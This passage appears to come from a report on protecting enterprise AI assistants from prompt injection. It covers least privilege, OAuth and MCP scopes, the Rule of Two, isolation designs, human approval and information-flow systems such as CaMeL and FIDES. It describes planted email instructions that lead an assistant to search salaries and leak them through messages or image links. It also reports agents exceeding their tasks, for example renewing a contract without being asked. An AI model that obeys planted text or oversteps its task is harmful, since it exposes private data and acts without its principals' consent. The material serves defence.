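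Giving the decision to a model that doesn't read the suspicious text would help against planted instructions. The checker that Klisura and colleagues tested received only the proposed query, the user's identity and the rules. A similar checker for Ben's assistant could compare his request for a mail summary with the proposed salary search, without reading the supplier's message. The checker could still make mistakes, and an attacker might influence it through the wording of the search, but not directly through the message.

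## Limiting what an assistant can reach and where it can send data

A checker like that would have to judge every search at the time the assistant proposed it. A company can decide some cases in advance, for example by giving the assistant that summarizes supplier mail no access to salaries. The payroll system would then block any salary search by that assistant, whatever the model had read.

This is least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its current task needs. Delegated access is broader because it is based on the person's rights, so an assistant summarizing Ben's mail can also reach the salary file he needs for other work.

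OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, illustrates the difference with an agent that pays invoices. The agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the renewal means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

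### Dividing up the access

The most direct approach is to run separate assistants for HR, finance and legal, each with its own connectors. For the company with three outside sources and four restricted data domains, this would cut the possible crossings from twelve to four if each domain had its own assistant and each assistant read only one outside source. The HR assistant would still have to read job applications, but an application could no longer lead it to the finance records.

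Copies of records, such as a salary spreadsheet in Ben's mailbox, can partly undo the separation between assistants. Agents that pass work to each other can undo it too, as AppOmni's ServiceNow test showed, so a company that separates its assistants also has to control which of them may call the others.

A company can also switch on a connector only for the tasks that need it. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project points out that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on what other tools are available in the same session. Disconnecting payroll while the assistant reads supplier mail removes one of Willison's three conditions for that session.

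An assistant's rights to read and to write should also be separate. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, recommend a different identity for each, so that an assistant looking up a record can't change it. In AppOmni's test, the ordinary user saw the restricted ticket only because an agent could write to another ticket. Few people seem to choose this protection when it is optional. According to the Model Context Protocol project, about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's connector. Read-only access can still leak data, because opening a web page counts as reading, and the address requested can contain the data.

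Credentials can also be temporary. OpenAI recommends issuing one for each task, then exchanging it for narrower ones that each work briefly and on a single system. A thief can't use a stolen one for long. The time limit helps less against planted text, which usually takes effect while the task is still running, so limiting what the credential can reach matters more in that case.

It also helps to keep credentials away from the model. Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's product, in which the model names a connector and other software adds the credential to the request. All 16 of their security checks had the expected result. But an assistant can still request payroll data through a connector without seeing the password, and the researchers judged that the risk from a connector with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15 out of 25.

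*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested what happens when permissions do match the task. Small open models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, sometimes chose actions outside their task after reading planted instructions. None of these choices led to a harmful action under any of three designs that limited permissions to the task. This is expected when software blocks everything outside the task. Two of the designs also added checks that brought no extra benefit. Someone still has to define the task's limits correctly, which is harder in a company than in a test.

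### What OAuth and MCP permissions can express

Most connectors get their permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives an access token with one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as "read files". MCP builds on OAuth for connectors that run over the web, but authorization is optional.

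Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July version of the standard, supports least privilege. Each token works for only one server, and a server must reject tokens meant for another. An assistant should also start with only the scopes it needs and ask for more when a server refuses a request.

Binding a token to one server stops a malicious mail connector from using its token to open the payroll system. It doesn't protect Ben, because his assistant legitimately holds tokens for both systems.

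Asking for more scopes later has a drawback too, because the procedure adds permissions but has no step for giving them up. Under the standard, an assistant that needs another permission should request it together with all those it requested before, so that earlier tasks keep working. An assistant that needed to change one file on Monday could still have that right on Tuesday, when it only has to read.

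Scopes are also coarse. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains, a scope can allow an agent to make transfers but can't limit it to transferring $100 to Bob. Similarly, permission to read Ben's files covers both a delivery schedule and the salary file. A proposed OAuth extension lets a permission include details such as the amount and the payee, but each action then needs its own permission, so the user must confirm every step.

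Even choosing the smallest sufficient permission can be difficult. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) analyzed the permission tables for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data, and for Google's services. About 30% of the Graph tasks and 3% of the main set of Google tasks had no single smallest choice, because each candidate allowed something that another did not.

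For example, a program can read basic information about a BigQuery project with either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services and includes the right to change data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. An administrator worried about tampering would choose the read-only permission, but an administrator worried about leaks might prefer the narrower one.

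Microsoft gives each of its permissions a privilege level from 1 to 4, but permissions at the same level can differ greatly in how many functions they reach. Two permissions that suit the same administrative task are both level 4, although one reaches 355 functions and the other 11. Xu generated the tasks from the tables rather than observing real assistants, so the 30% figure doesn't show how often administrators face this choice.

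Letting a model choose the permissions helps only partly. Six leading models almost always avoided permissions that were clearly too broad, but in 22.1% of decisions they picked one when another option was as good or better on all four of Xu's risk measures. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

Users usually approve access once. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that OAuth records consent when the user grants access, but the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. Ben connected payroll so that he could ask about pay, and the same consent covers a search that a supplier's email triggered months later.

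Companies have been asking for fewer consent screens. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026), an MCP maintainer describes repeated consent prompts as one of the biggest complaints from businesses and announces an extension that lets them manage access centrally. According to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, an administrator approves a connector in Claude once, and employees receive it according to their existing groups and roles, ready to use when they first sign in.

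That makes it easier to give the payroll connector only to the people who need it. Those people, including Ben, then have it from the start, so the company still has to decide which conversations it should be active in.

The Model Context Protocol standard is unfinished for agents that work without a user present. Its August roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says that authorization is still built around a person approving access in a browser. The planned work includes a standard way for an agent to prove its own identity or to pass a smaller set of rights to another agent.

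### Meta's Rule of Two

If permissions can't be made to fit every task, a company can still rule out the most dangerous combinations. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) holds that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

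Meta's rule draws on Willison's three conditions, but its third property is wider because it covers making changes as well as sending data out. The rule therefore applies to the ServiceNow test, in which nothing left the company, and to an agent that changes a supplier's bank details without revealing any data.

Ben's assistant has all three properties, and the company can remove any one of them.

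| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What Ben loses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy input | It reads salaries and sends mail, but reads messages only from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from most suppliers | Someone takes over a trusted sender's account |
| B, private data | It reads and answers supplier mail, but can't open salaries or other confidential records | Comparisons with budgets, contracts and earlier correspondence | Planted text leads it to send false statements in Ben's name |
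| C, changes and outside communication | It reads both and shows Ben the answer, and he approves anything it sends | Automatic replies and free use of the web | Planted text distorts the answer, or puts salaries in a summary that Ben passes on |

Removing private data is hard because Ben's mailbox is itself private. To follow the rule strictly, the company would have to give the assistant only the new supplier messages, without the rest of his mail. Removing outside communication takes more than removing the tool for sending mail, because the assistant can still send data out if its answer can load an image from an outside address.

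Meta allows an agent to change which two of the properties it has during a session if it does so safely. Ben's assistant could research a supplier on the web, then lose its means of sending anything out before it opens the salary file. Any planted text would still be in the context and could distort the answer, but it couldn't get the assistant to send the salaries out. The assistant must not regain its means of sending data, because it would then have all three properties.

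A task that needs all three requires either a new session or supervision. A new session gives the model a fresh context, but this protects Ben only if the assistant's memory also contains no planted text. In CoSnitch, saved instructions carried over from one conversation to the next.

The rule is useful mainly because an administrator can apply it without predicting what an attacker will write. It helps less with deciding what counts as sensitive or trustworthy, and Meta says it doesn't replace least privilege. An assistant that can read private data and take actions can still make a serious mistake even if it receives no untrusted input.

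### Fixing the steps before the model reads the mail

A company may want an assistant to do more than the Rule of Two seems to allow. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs for agents that read untrusted text and still act. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read such text, the text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

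In the *plan-then-execute* design, the model lists its steps before it reads any outside material. For Ben's request, the plan would be to read this week's supplier mail, summarize it and show him the result. A planted instruction can't add a salary search because the list is already fixed. For the same reason, the assistant can't follow up on what it finds, such as by looking up a contract that a supplier mentions.

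This works less well if Ben asks the assistant to reply to a supplier with the information the supplier wants. The plan then has to include a search of his records and an email. Planted text can't change the order of those steps, but it can influence what the assistant searches for and what it writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this weakness of the design with almost the same example. A company could limit the search to order records when it makes the plan. The reply could then leak order details but not pay records.

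In the *dual LLM* design, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never reads the mail. A quarantined model with no tools reads the mail instead. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's result under a label, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. The software replaces the label with the contents when the tool needs them.

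Planted text can still manipulate the quarantined model into writing whatever an attacker chooses, so the design protects the salaries only if that model never receives them. If Ben wants a supplier's letter compared with the payroll, one model has to read both. The assistant could show him the comparison on his own screen, but it shouldn't automatically send the result to anyone.

*Map-reduce* goes further and gives each message to its own isolated model, which may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no to whether the message contains an invoice. A malicious message can still cause its own misclassification, but it can't affect how the assistant treats the others. This works for sorting a thousand emails or job applications, but it can't produce the summary Ben asked for, because a summary is free text.

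The *action-selector* design is even more restrictive. The model turns Ben's request into one of a few fixed commands, such as showing unread mail from suppliers, and never receives the results. Text in the mail therefore can't affect the model, but Ben has to read the messages himself.

The *code-then-execute* design, a more flexible version of plan-then-execute, has the model write a short program for the task. CaMeL is one example. The last design, *context minimization*, deletes the user's request once the model has acted on it, so that text hidden in the request can't affect the final answer. This might have limited an attack like SearchLeak, where the assistant received the attacker's text as the user's request, but it would not have prevented the first search.

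Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the plan-then-execute and dual LLM designs to make an email assistant only slightly less useful in most cases, since outside messages should rarely decide which steps it takes. They didn't measure this. Their expectation seems right for a request like "tell my regular contacts I'm on vacation next week", but too optimistic for a finance manager who wants her assistant to deal with whatever the suppliers have sent.

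### Closing the ways out

Limits on outgoing data matter most when the assistant has already read something it shouldn't have. The controls differ in what they cost the user:

| Control | What it prevents | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking outside images and links in answers | The browser, or a click, sending data to an attacker's address | Pictures and working links from outside sources |
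| A list of permitted addresses | Contact with any site not on the list | Any useful site that nobody has added |
| Limits on the web-request tool | The assistant putting data into an address it composed | Searches and forms on outside sites |
| An isolated environment for code | Programs reaching the network or other systems | Programs that download data or use online services |

Meta suggests letting the assistant open only web addresses that came from a trusted source, never ones it wrote itself. This is one of the better limits on web requests because the assistant can still open a page from a trusted search result but can't add data such as a salary to the request.

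Published attacks on Copilot, Agentforce and Rovo have exposed gaps in every kind of control in the table. The controls are still worth using because an attacker has to find a gap that the vendor hasn't closed, but none of them guarantees that data can't leave. A company should regularly recheck its list of permitted addresses, since the services behind them change.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an isolated program with no network access can still reveal data through its output, such as a chart of salaries by department. The chart does no harm if it goes only to Ben, but isolating the program doesn't prevent a leak if the assistant then adds the chart to a report for the whole company.

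The controls also have to cover ordinary tools, because an assistant that can email any address can send data out without a hidden image. Restricting it to known recipients blocks strangers, but the attacker may be a known supplier. Destinations inside the company, such as tickets and shared folders, need limits as well.

OpenAI advises companies to place each limit as close as possible to the effect it should prevent. For example, a payment system should enforce its own maximum instead of relying on the assistant to stay under one. The Model Context Protocol project gives similar advice about the labels that mark a tool as read-only or as reaching outside systems. These labels can help decide when to ask the user, but a malicious server can falsify them, so a firm guarantee requires network controls or isolation.

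### Asking a person to approve

Meta's rule and many products rely on human approval for actions that these limits can't safely allow. Approval can work well when requests are rare and clear. For example, Ben would probably refuse a request, made during a mail summary, to send twelve people's salaries to an outside address.

A real request is often less clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users turn on because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both problems.)

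In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on each action individually allowed an average of 40.3% of those seven.

Yan compared this with two ways of reducing the interruptions. In one group, a model reviewed the actions automatically, and about 46% of the unrequested ones went through. In another, participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. That group saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but about 60% of the unrequested actions went through.

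The rules were weak because participants chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved most of what they saw, and 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group had human approval.

These figures may not apply to a finance director reviewing real payments, who has more knowledge and more to lose. But Yan's agent exceeded its task without any attacker, and an attacker would try to make the request look routine. As a rough illustration, if a model followed 10% of planted instructions and Ben approved the resulting actions as often as Yan's participants did, about 4% of the attacks would succeed. Ben would stop more than half of the actions that reached him, which is useful but much weaker than a rule that blocks them.

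Better approval prompts may help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a review screen that restates what the user wanted, identifies the exact action and shows its combined effect with earlier steps. People using it approved fewer unsafe actions than people who saw the same evidence as a log, and they decided faster. The sample was too small to confirm the difference in approvals, but a screen like this might help Ben, because "Send a supplier figures from the salary file, which you did not mention" looks more suspicious than "Send email to supplier".

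Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful user approving a draft may miss data concealed in it, and that checking a message by voice is harder than on a screen. They also advise against skipping approval for internal mail, since planted text could make the assistant ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

Approval often comes too late as well. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads sensitive customer records and drafts a reply. A person can stop the reply, but the agent has already read the records and might disclose them another way. That is another reason to ask Ben before the assistant opens the salary file. He would get such a request only when a task unexpectedly needed pay data, so he would have less reason to approve it without reading it.

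Another model can supervise the assistant when no person is available, such as during an overnight job. Meta is researching agents that oversee other agents, and OpenAI describes "guardian agents" that evaluate requests for access. OpenAI says such an advisory check should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

### What logs can show afterwards

If all of these controls fail, the company needs to find out what happened. OpenAI recommends recording at least who started the task, which agent carried it out, what the task was, which tool the agent used, where any data went, who or what approved the action, and what changed as a result.

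The task is the most useful of these in Ben's case because it links the salary search to a summary of supplier mail. Software could use that link to raise an alert while the task is still running.

Logs should also record attempts separately from their results. If the assistant tried to send the salaries and a filter blocked the request, the control worked and the company has a warning. If the request went through, the company may have to notify its employees. Telling these cases apart can require combining records from the assistant, the payroll system and the network, since each covers only part of the sequence.

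Investigators can't be certain, even with a complete log, which sentence the model was following, so they have to infer it from what was in the context. They need the text of the email and perhaps the prompts and answers, which may contain the salaries the company is trying to protect. A log that stores every answer in full would become another copy of the HR records, with its own access list to maintain. OpenAI suggests keeping references and decisions while removing or shielding sensitive content.

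After an incident, some of the evidence belongs to the vendor. A company that uses a hosted assistant can't inspect the vendor's internal systems, so it should find out in advance which records the vendor will provide.

Investigators also have to stop further damage, though they can't recover data that someone outside has already read, such as a salary list. Ending a task doesn't necessarily cancel a token that another service has already received, and work already under way can continue after the token is canceled. OpenAI therefore advises companies to be able to end tasks and cancel tokens, and to practice both before giving agents more freedom.

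### Separation and the questions companies want answered

Separation limits the damage even if the model follows planted instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they and their defenses rely on current language models. They recommend building agents for particular applications, with clear limits on what each can do. If planted text takes over an assistant that can read only purchase orders, the attacker can't use it to get medical notes.

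The argument against using separate assistants is that companies buy assistants to connect information. If Ben wants to know what closing an office would cost, he needs salaries, the lease and legal advice about redundancies. With three separate assistants, he would have to ask three times and combine the answers himself, probably in a spreadsheet that he then saves somewhere. Meta concedes that some of the uses people most want will be hard to fit within its rule. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push employees toward tools the company doesn't manage. None of the controls described here would protect a salary file that an employee pastes into a personal chatbot.

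The conflict is limited because Ben's question about the office doesn't require mail from strangers. An assistant could combine HR, finance and legal records in one session if the session contained no outside text and only Ben could see the answer. A second assistant could summarize the supplier mail without access to those records. This separation would block only tasks that need both the mail and the records, such as checking a recruitment agency's invoice against the salaries of the people it placed, and Ben could approve those individually.

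That tradeoff seems good for HR and payroll, where a leak is serious and such tasks are fairly rare. It is worse for a purchasing department, which compares outside mail with internal records all day.

It also assumes that internal records contain only internal text. But a personnel file often begins with a job application, and a legal file may be full of letters from opposing lawyers. Disconnecting the mailbox would therefore not be enough to keep outsiders' text away from salary data. The software would also have to track who wrote each document, and sometimes each paragraph.

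## Tracking where data came from and who may receive it

Information-flow control tracks who wrote a piece of text and who may read it. The software labels data with its permitted readers and how far it is trusted, carries the labels along when data is combined, and checks them before each action. An access control list determines whether Ben may open the salary file, while information-flow control also determines where his assistant may send the salaries after reading them and whether a supplier's text may influence that step.

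Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace the idea of tracking where data came from and who may receive it to three works from the 1970s. Bell and LaPadula's model of 1973 stops sensitive data from flowing to anyone not authorized to receive it. In 1976 Denning described a general scheme in which every piece of data has a security class and may move only in directions the ordering of the classes allows. Biba's model of 1977 applies similar rules to trust, so that unreliable data can't influence actions that need reliable data.

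### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply these ideas to AI agents at Microsoft. Each item has two labels. One lists the people who may read it, and the other marks it as trusted or untrusted. Because the software can't tell which source influenced which sentence of the model's output, it assumes that all of them did. Two rules for combining labels follow:

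- The context's permitted readers are the people who may read every source in it.
- The context is untrusted if any source in it is untrusted.

If R(d) is the set of people who may read document d, then a context containing documents d₁ to dₙ may be read only by people in R(d₁) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ). Whatever the model writes from that context gets the same two labels as the context, one for where the data came from and one for who may receive it.

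Suppose Ben asks privately what a legal dispute might cost, and his assistant reads both the salary file and the legal memo. Only people permitted to read both documents may receive the answer: {Ana, Ben, Chen} ∩ {Ben, Chen, Dev, Eli} = {Ben, Chen}.

Two more rules apply when the assistant tries to act. The reader rule allows data to go only to people in that set, so the software allows a message to Chen and blocks one to Dev. It would block the message to Dev even if the model had used only the memo, because it can't verify that the model used nothing else. The trust rule allows the assistant to take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the context is trusted.

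The reader rule has the same logic as the participant check that Bhatt and colleagues propose, but it takes effect later. Ben can use both documents in a private session, and the software restricts only where the result goes.

### What an outside email changes

Now suppose the assistant also reads an email that a supplier sent to Ben and Chen. The context becomes untrusted, but its permitted readers are still Ben and Chen, because the supplier, Ben and Chen may all read that email.

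A company can require the assistant to meet both rules before it sends anything, or accept either one. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept either rule for tools that send data but require the trust rule for other consequential actions.

| Message | Reader rule alone | Both rules | Either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Chen, without the outside email | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
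| To Dev, without the outside email | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| To Chen, with the outside email | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| To Dev, with the outside email | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| To the supplier, with the outside email | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The looser rule allows the message to Dev in the second row because nothing untrusted could have caused it. The software treats the message as Ben's deliberate choice to share the figures with Dev. Once outside text is in the context, that assumption no longer holds, and the assistant may write only to people who could already read everything in the context. A planted instruction therefore can't get the salaries to the supplier, even if the software doesn't detect it.

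The looser rule doesn't protect against the model's own mistakes. If the model misreads Ben's request in a trusted context and writes to Dev instead of Chen, the message goes out. Planted text can still make the assistant send Chen something false.

The looser rule also relies heavily on the trust labels. In SearchLeak, the attacker's text arrived where the user's request normally goes, and these systems treat text there as trusted. The looser rule would have let the data leave, while the reader rule would have blocked it because an outside server is not on any salary file's list. If the company trusts all internal documents, Eli could also plant an instruction in one and have the salaries sent to himself. For pay and legal advice, always applying the reader rule seems safer, although Ben would have to approve each exception.

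If the supplier had written only to Ben, Ben would be the only permitted reader, and the reader rule would block even the message to Chen.

Costa and colleagues treat showing an answer to the user, as opposed to sending it elsewhere, as harmless by default. The finance manager can therefore still compare her supplier's price with the contract on her own screen, which a flat ban on mixing outside mail with internal files would prevent. But the software would have to count loading an outside image, as happened in EchoLeak, as sending data.

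### Keeping outside text away from the planner

One supplier's email makes the context untrusted for the rest of the session. If the company requires both rules, Ben's assistant can't even send Chen a summary of that email. Two systems from 2025 avoid this by keeping outside text away from the model that plans the work, as in Willison's dual LLM design.

CaMeL comes from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it an exception to "alarmingly little progress" over the previous two and a half years. If Ben asks for a summary of the week's supplier mail and wants it sent to Chen, CaMeL works as follows:

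1. A privileged model reads Ben's request and writes a short program for the task. According to TechSpot, it uses a stripped-down version of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the mail without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the mail and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.
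5. Before the program sends the summary, the interpreter checks those records against the rules for the mail tool. It can then send the message, block it or ask Ben.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, plans one step at a time:

1. The planning model reads Ben's request and asks for the mail.
2. The software labels each part of the result. It leaves trusted parts visible, perhaps the dates, and stores the untrusted subjects and texts in variables. The planning model receives only the variables' names.
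3. The planning model asks a quarantined model to summarize the contents of those variables. The software puts the summary in a new variable, which is also untrusted.
4. The planning model asks to send that variable to Chen.
5. The software checks the labels and, if the rules allow the message, replaces the variable's name with the summary and sends it.

In both systems, the decision to write to Chen comes only from Ben's request, even though the words of the message come from suppliers. A company can therefore require that the decision and the recipient be trusted while accepting untrusted text in the message. A supplier's instruction to look up salaries would reach only a model that can't search for anything.

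CaMeL and FIDES differ when the next step depends on what the mail contains. CaMeL's privileged model can't revise its plan after the results come in. In FIDES, the planning model may read the contents of a variable, but the context then becomes untrusted and the software restricts later actions.

As a compromise, FIDES also lets the planning model send the quarantined model a question that can only be answered yes or no. For example, Ben may want a meeting added to his calendar if anyone has asked for one. A yes or no contains too little information to carry an instruction, so the company may choose to let the planning model act on it. A second query then extracts the date and participants. A malicious email could still cause a false yes and a meeting with the wrong people, but it couldn't turn a calendar task into a salary search.

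### What the guarantees cover

Filters and training make a model less likely to follow planted text. Systems that track where data came from and who may receive it block any action that breaks their rules, even if the model follows planted text, as long as the labels and rules are right.

Costa and colleagues prove that their design has explicit secrecy, meaning that restricted data can't flow directly to a place where it isn't allowed. This doesn't cover what people can infer from the assistant's behavior. If the assistant writes to Dev only when somebody's salary exceeds a certain amount, Dev learns something even from a blank message. Preventing this completely would require barring the assistant from almost any visible action after it had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

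In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They proved its guarantee in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, and the proof covers the software that calls the model. They report that CaMeL has no comparable proof. They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, including one involving what a program reveals by skipping a step and another involving ordinary code outside the tracked part of the system. On a set of banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

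In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the agent write each step as a program in a strict language. Before a program runs, a standard tool for that language rejects it if it could break the rules. They report that their agents completed more tasks than CaMeL on the same benchmark, across a range of models and attacks.

The guarantees of FIDES and CaMeL assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so they don't cover a malicious connector or an attacker who types into the chat. They also depend on people to supply correct labels and rules.

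### Security and task completion in tests

Most of this research uses AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and attacks that plant text in the data. Costa and colleagues used it to test FIDES with GPT-4o against attacks whose author knows which tools the agent has. Of these attacks, 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none succeeded with the checks on.

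Three attacks succeeded against the full system under AgentDojo's scoring. The researchers inspected cases like these by hand and excluded attacks that the software had blocked, messages that the rules permitted, and text changes that revealed nothing confidential.

The labels in this test were also unusually good. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the attacker could never write in a place that the software trusted. The result shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but a company labeling its own data doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear.

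The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered much of the loss, except in travel, where GPT-4o often misused the variables. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled them better and raised FIDES's result for travel from 41% to 68%. Other losses would remain with any model, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment, and FIDES is designed to prevent that. CaMeL has the same difficulty. Garby and colleagues report that turning on its policy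 checks halved its task completion in banking.

### Counting the questions an assistant has to ask

Kolluri and colleagues consider such comparisons, which set a protected agent that never asks for help against an unprotected one that takes every action unsupervised, unfair. In practice, a company would make the unprotected agent ask before each consequential action. The researchers therefore measured how many tasks an agent can finish without having to ask.

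With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asks for approval before every consequential action finished 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without having to ask. FIDES, which needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule, finished 50.1% without asking. By this measure, label checks make an assistant more useful because they identify the actions that don't need a person's approval.

The researchers' own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It gives the planning model the labels and rules, so the model can avoid reading untrusted text it doesn't need. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text, meaning to vouch for it. If a harmless email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many interventions as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 across the completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

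Endorsement saves effort by giving one decision more weight. If Ben endorses a supplier's email, every sentence in it becomes trusted, including any he skimmed or couldn't see. The researchers assumed that people would catch every malicious request, but Yan's participants approved many actions they hadn't asked for, so the real protection would be weaker. Endorsement seems reasonable for a short message from a known colleague and risky for a long attachment from a stranger.

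*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends label checks to assistants that run programs. Software can predict what an action like "send email" will do, but it often can't predict what a program will do, so Flowsh monitors each program as it runs and adds the labels of every file the program opens and every website it contacts. Flowsh holds changes to files until it has checked them, and it checks network requests before they are sent because they can't be undone.

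The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, running each three times. They assumed the strongest possible attacker, one who writes everything the model produces after it reads planted text. Without a defense or anyone to approve actions, all 51 attacks succeeded. With Flowsh, 40 attacks reached a model and none succeeded.

The results for legitimate work depended on the data that each task needed.

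| Data the task needs | Completed with nobody to ask | Completed with a person to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Only trusted data | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Some untrusted data, nothing confidential | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Both untrusted and confidential data | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

The last row describes an assistant that reads supplier mail and company records together. It failed more than three-quarters of the time when it had no person to ask. When a person was available, it asked roughly 2.5 questions for each task it completed. A finance director could tolerate that many questions if the answers were good, but the approver in this test never made a mistake.

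Across all 17 tasks, Flowsh averaged 1.2 questions per completed task, compared with 6.7 for an agent that had to ask about every action it couldn't prove safe. However, Flowsh completed fewer runs (88.2%, compared with 96.1%) and made tasks take 17% to 34% longer.

### Labels that last until the next request

Planted text can take effect some time after an assistant retrieves it. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice that an assistant retrieves and stores on Monday. On Tuesday, the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice they discussed. The invoice may contain an instruction to the model or just the attacker's bank account number. The account number is harder to stop, because the assistant can do what the user asked and still pay the wrong person.

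Their system, SPA, writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs, and checks the labels along every possible path through the plan. It saves results with their labels. For the next request, the planning model receives a description of each saved item, such as an invoice from a certain supplier, but not its contents. SPA would therefore reject Tuesday's plan, because the payment step would use an untrusted account number. Flowsh also stores labels with files, so the labels remain in later sessions.

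SPA's results raise the question of whether the label checks' benefits outweigh their drawbacks. The researchers ran 949 attacks on AgentDojo's original tasks, then repeated them on a version that splits each task into several requests.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
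| Several linked requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several linked requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

On single requests, the checks stopped four more attacks out of 949, because planning before reading had already stopped nearly all of them. With the checks on, almost half of the tasks that had been completed without them were no longer completed. Based on these results alone, a company might keep the fixed plan and drop the labels.

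But the attacks were mostly instructions, which a fixed plan handles well. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their test barely covers attacks that are stored in memory and take effect later. It also provides little evidence about false account numbers, where the labels should matter most. The labels are probably worth having for payments, because rejecting a plan does much less harm than sending money to a criminal, but they may not be worth having for sorting mail.

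### Checks inside the database

Labels are of little use if the assistant can get the same data by another route. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) propose data flow control, which puts the checks in the database so that they apply to every agent that uses it. An administrator writes a rule about how data may be combined, and the software adds the rule to each query before it runs.

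Such a rule can cover cases that an access list can't. Suppose managers may see average pay by department but not individual salaries. If a department has only one employee, the average is that person's salary, so a rule can remove any result based on fewer than three people.

Another rule guards against planted text. Each database row is marked as checked or unchecked, and text from users or agents starts out unchecked. The database drops any result that draws on an unchecked row, so the text never reaches the model. This would suit a payroll system, where few rows need to contain free text, better than Agentforce, where a person or classifier would have to check each sales lead first.

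In early tests on standard database queries, the rules added almost no time in most cases. Methods that record the full history of each result had at least ten times as much overhead. The researchers didn't test any attacks, and their rules apply only inside one database. Once a result is in the model's context, another system has to track it.

### When labels grow until nothing is allowed

Labels only become more restrictive as a session goes on. By midday, Ben's assistant may have read the salary file, the memo and several emails addressed only to him. Its context is then untrusted, and he is the only permitted reader, so it can't send anything to anyone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, calls this "label explosion" and warns that it defeats the purpose of labels.

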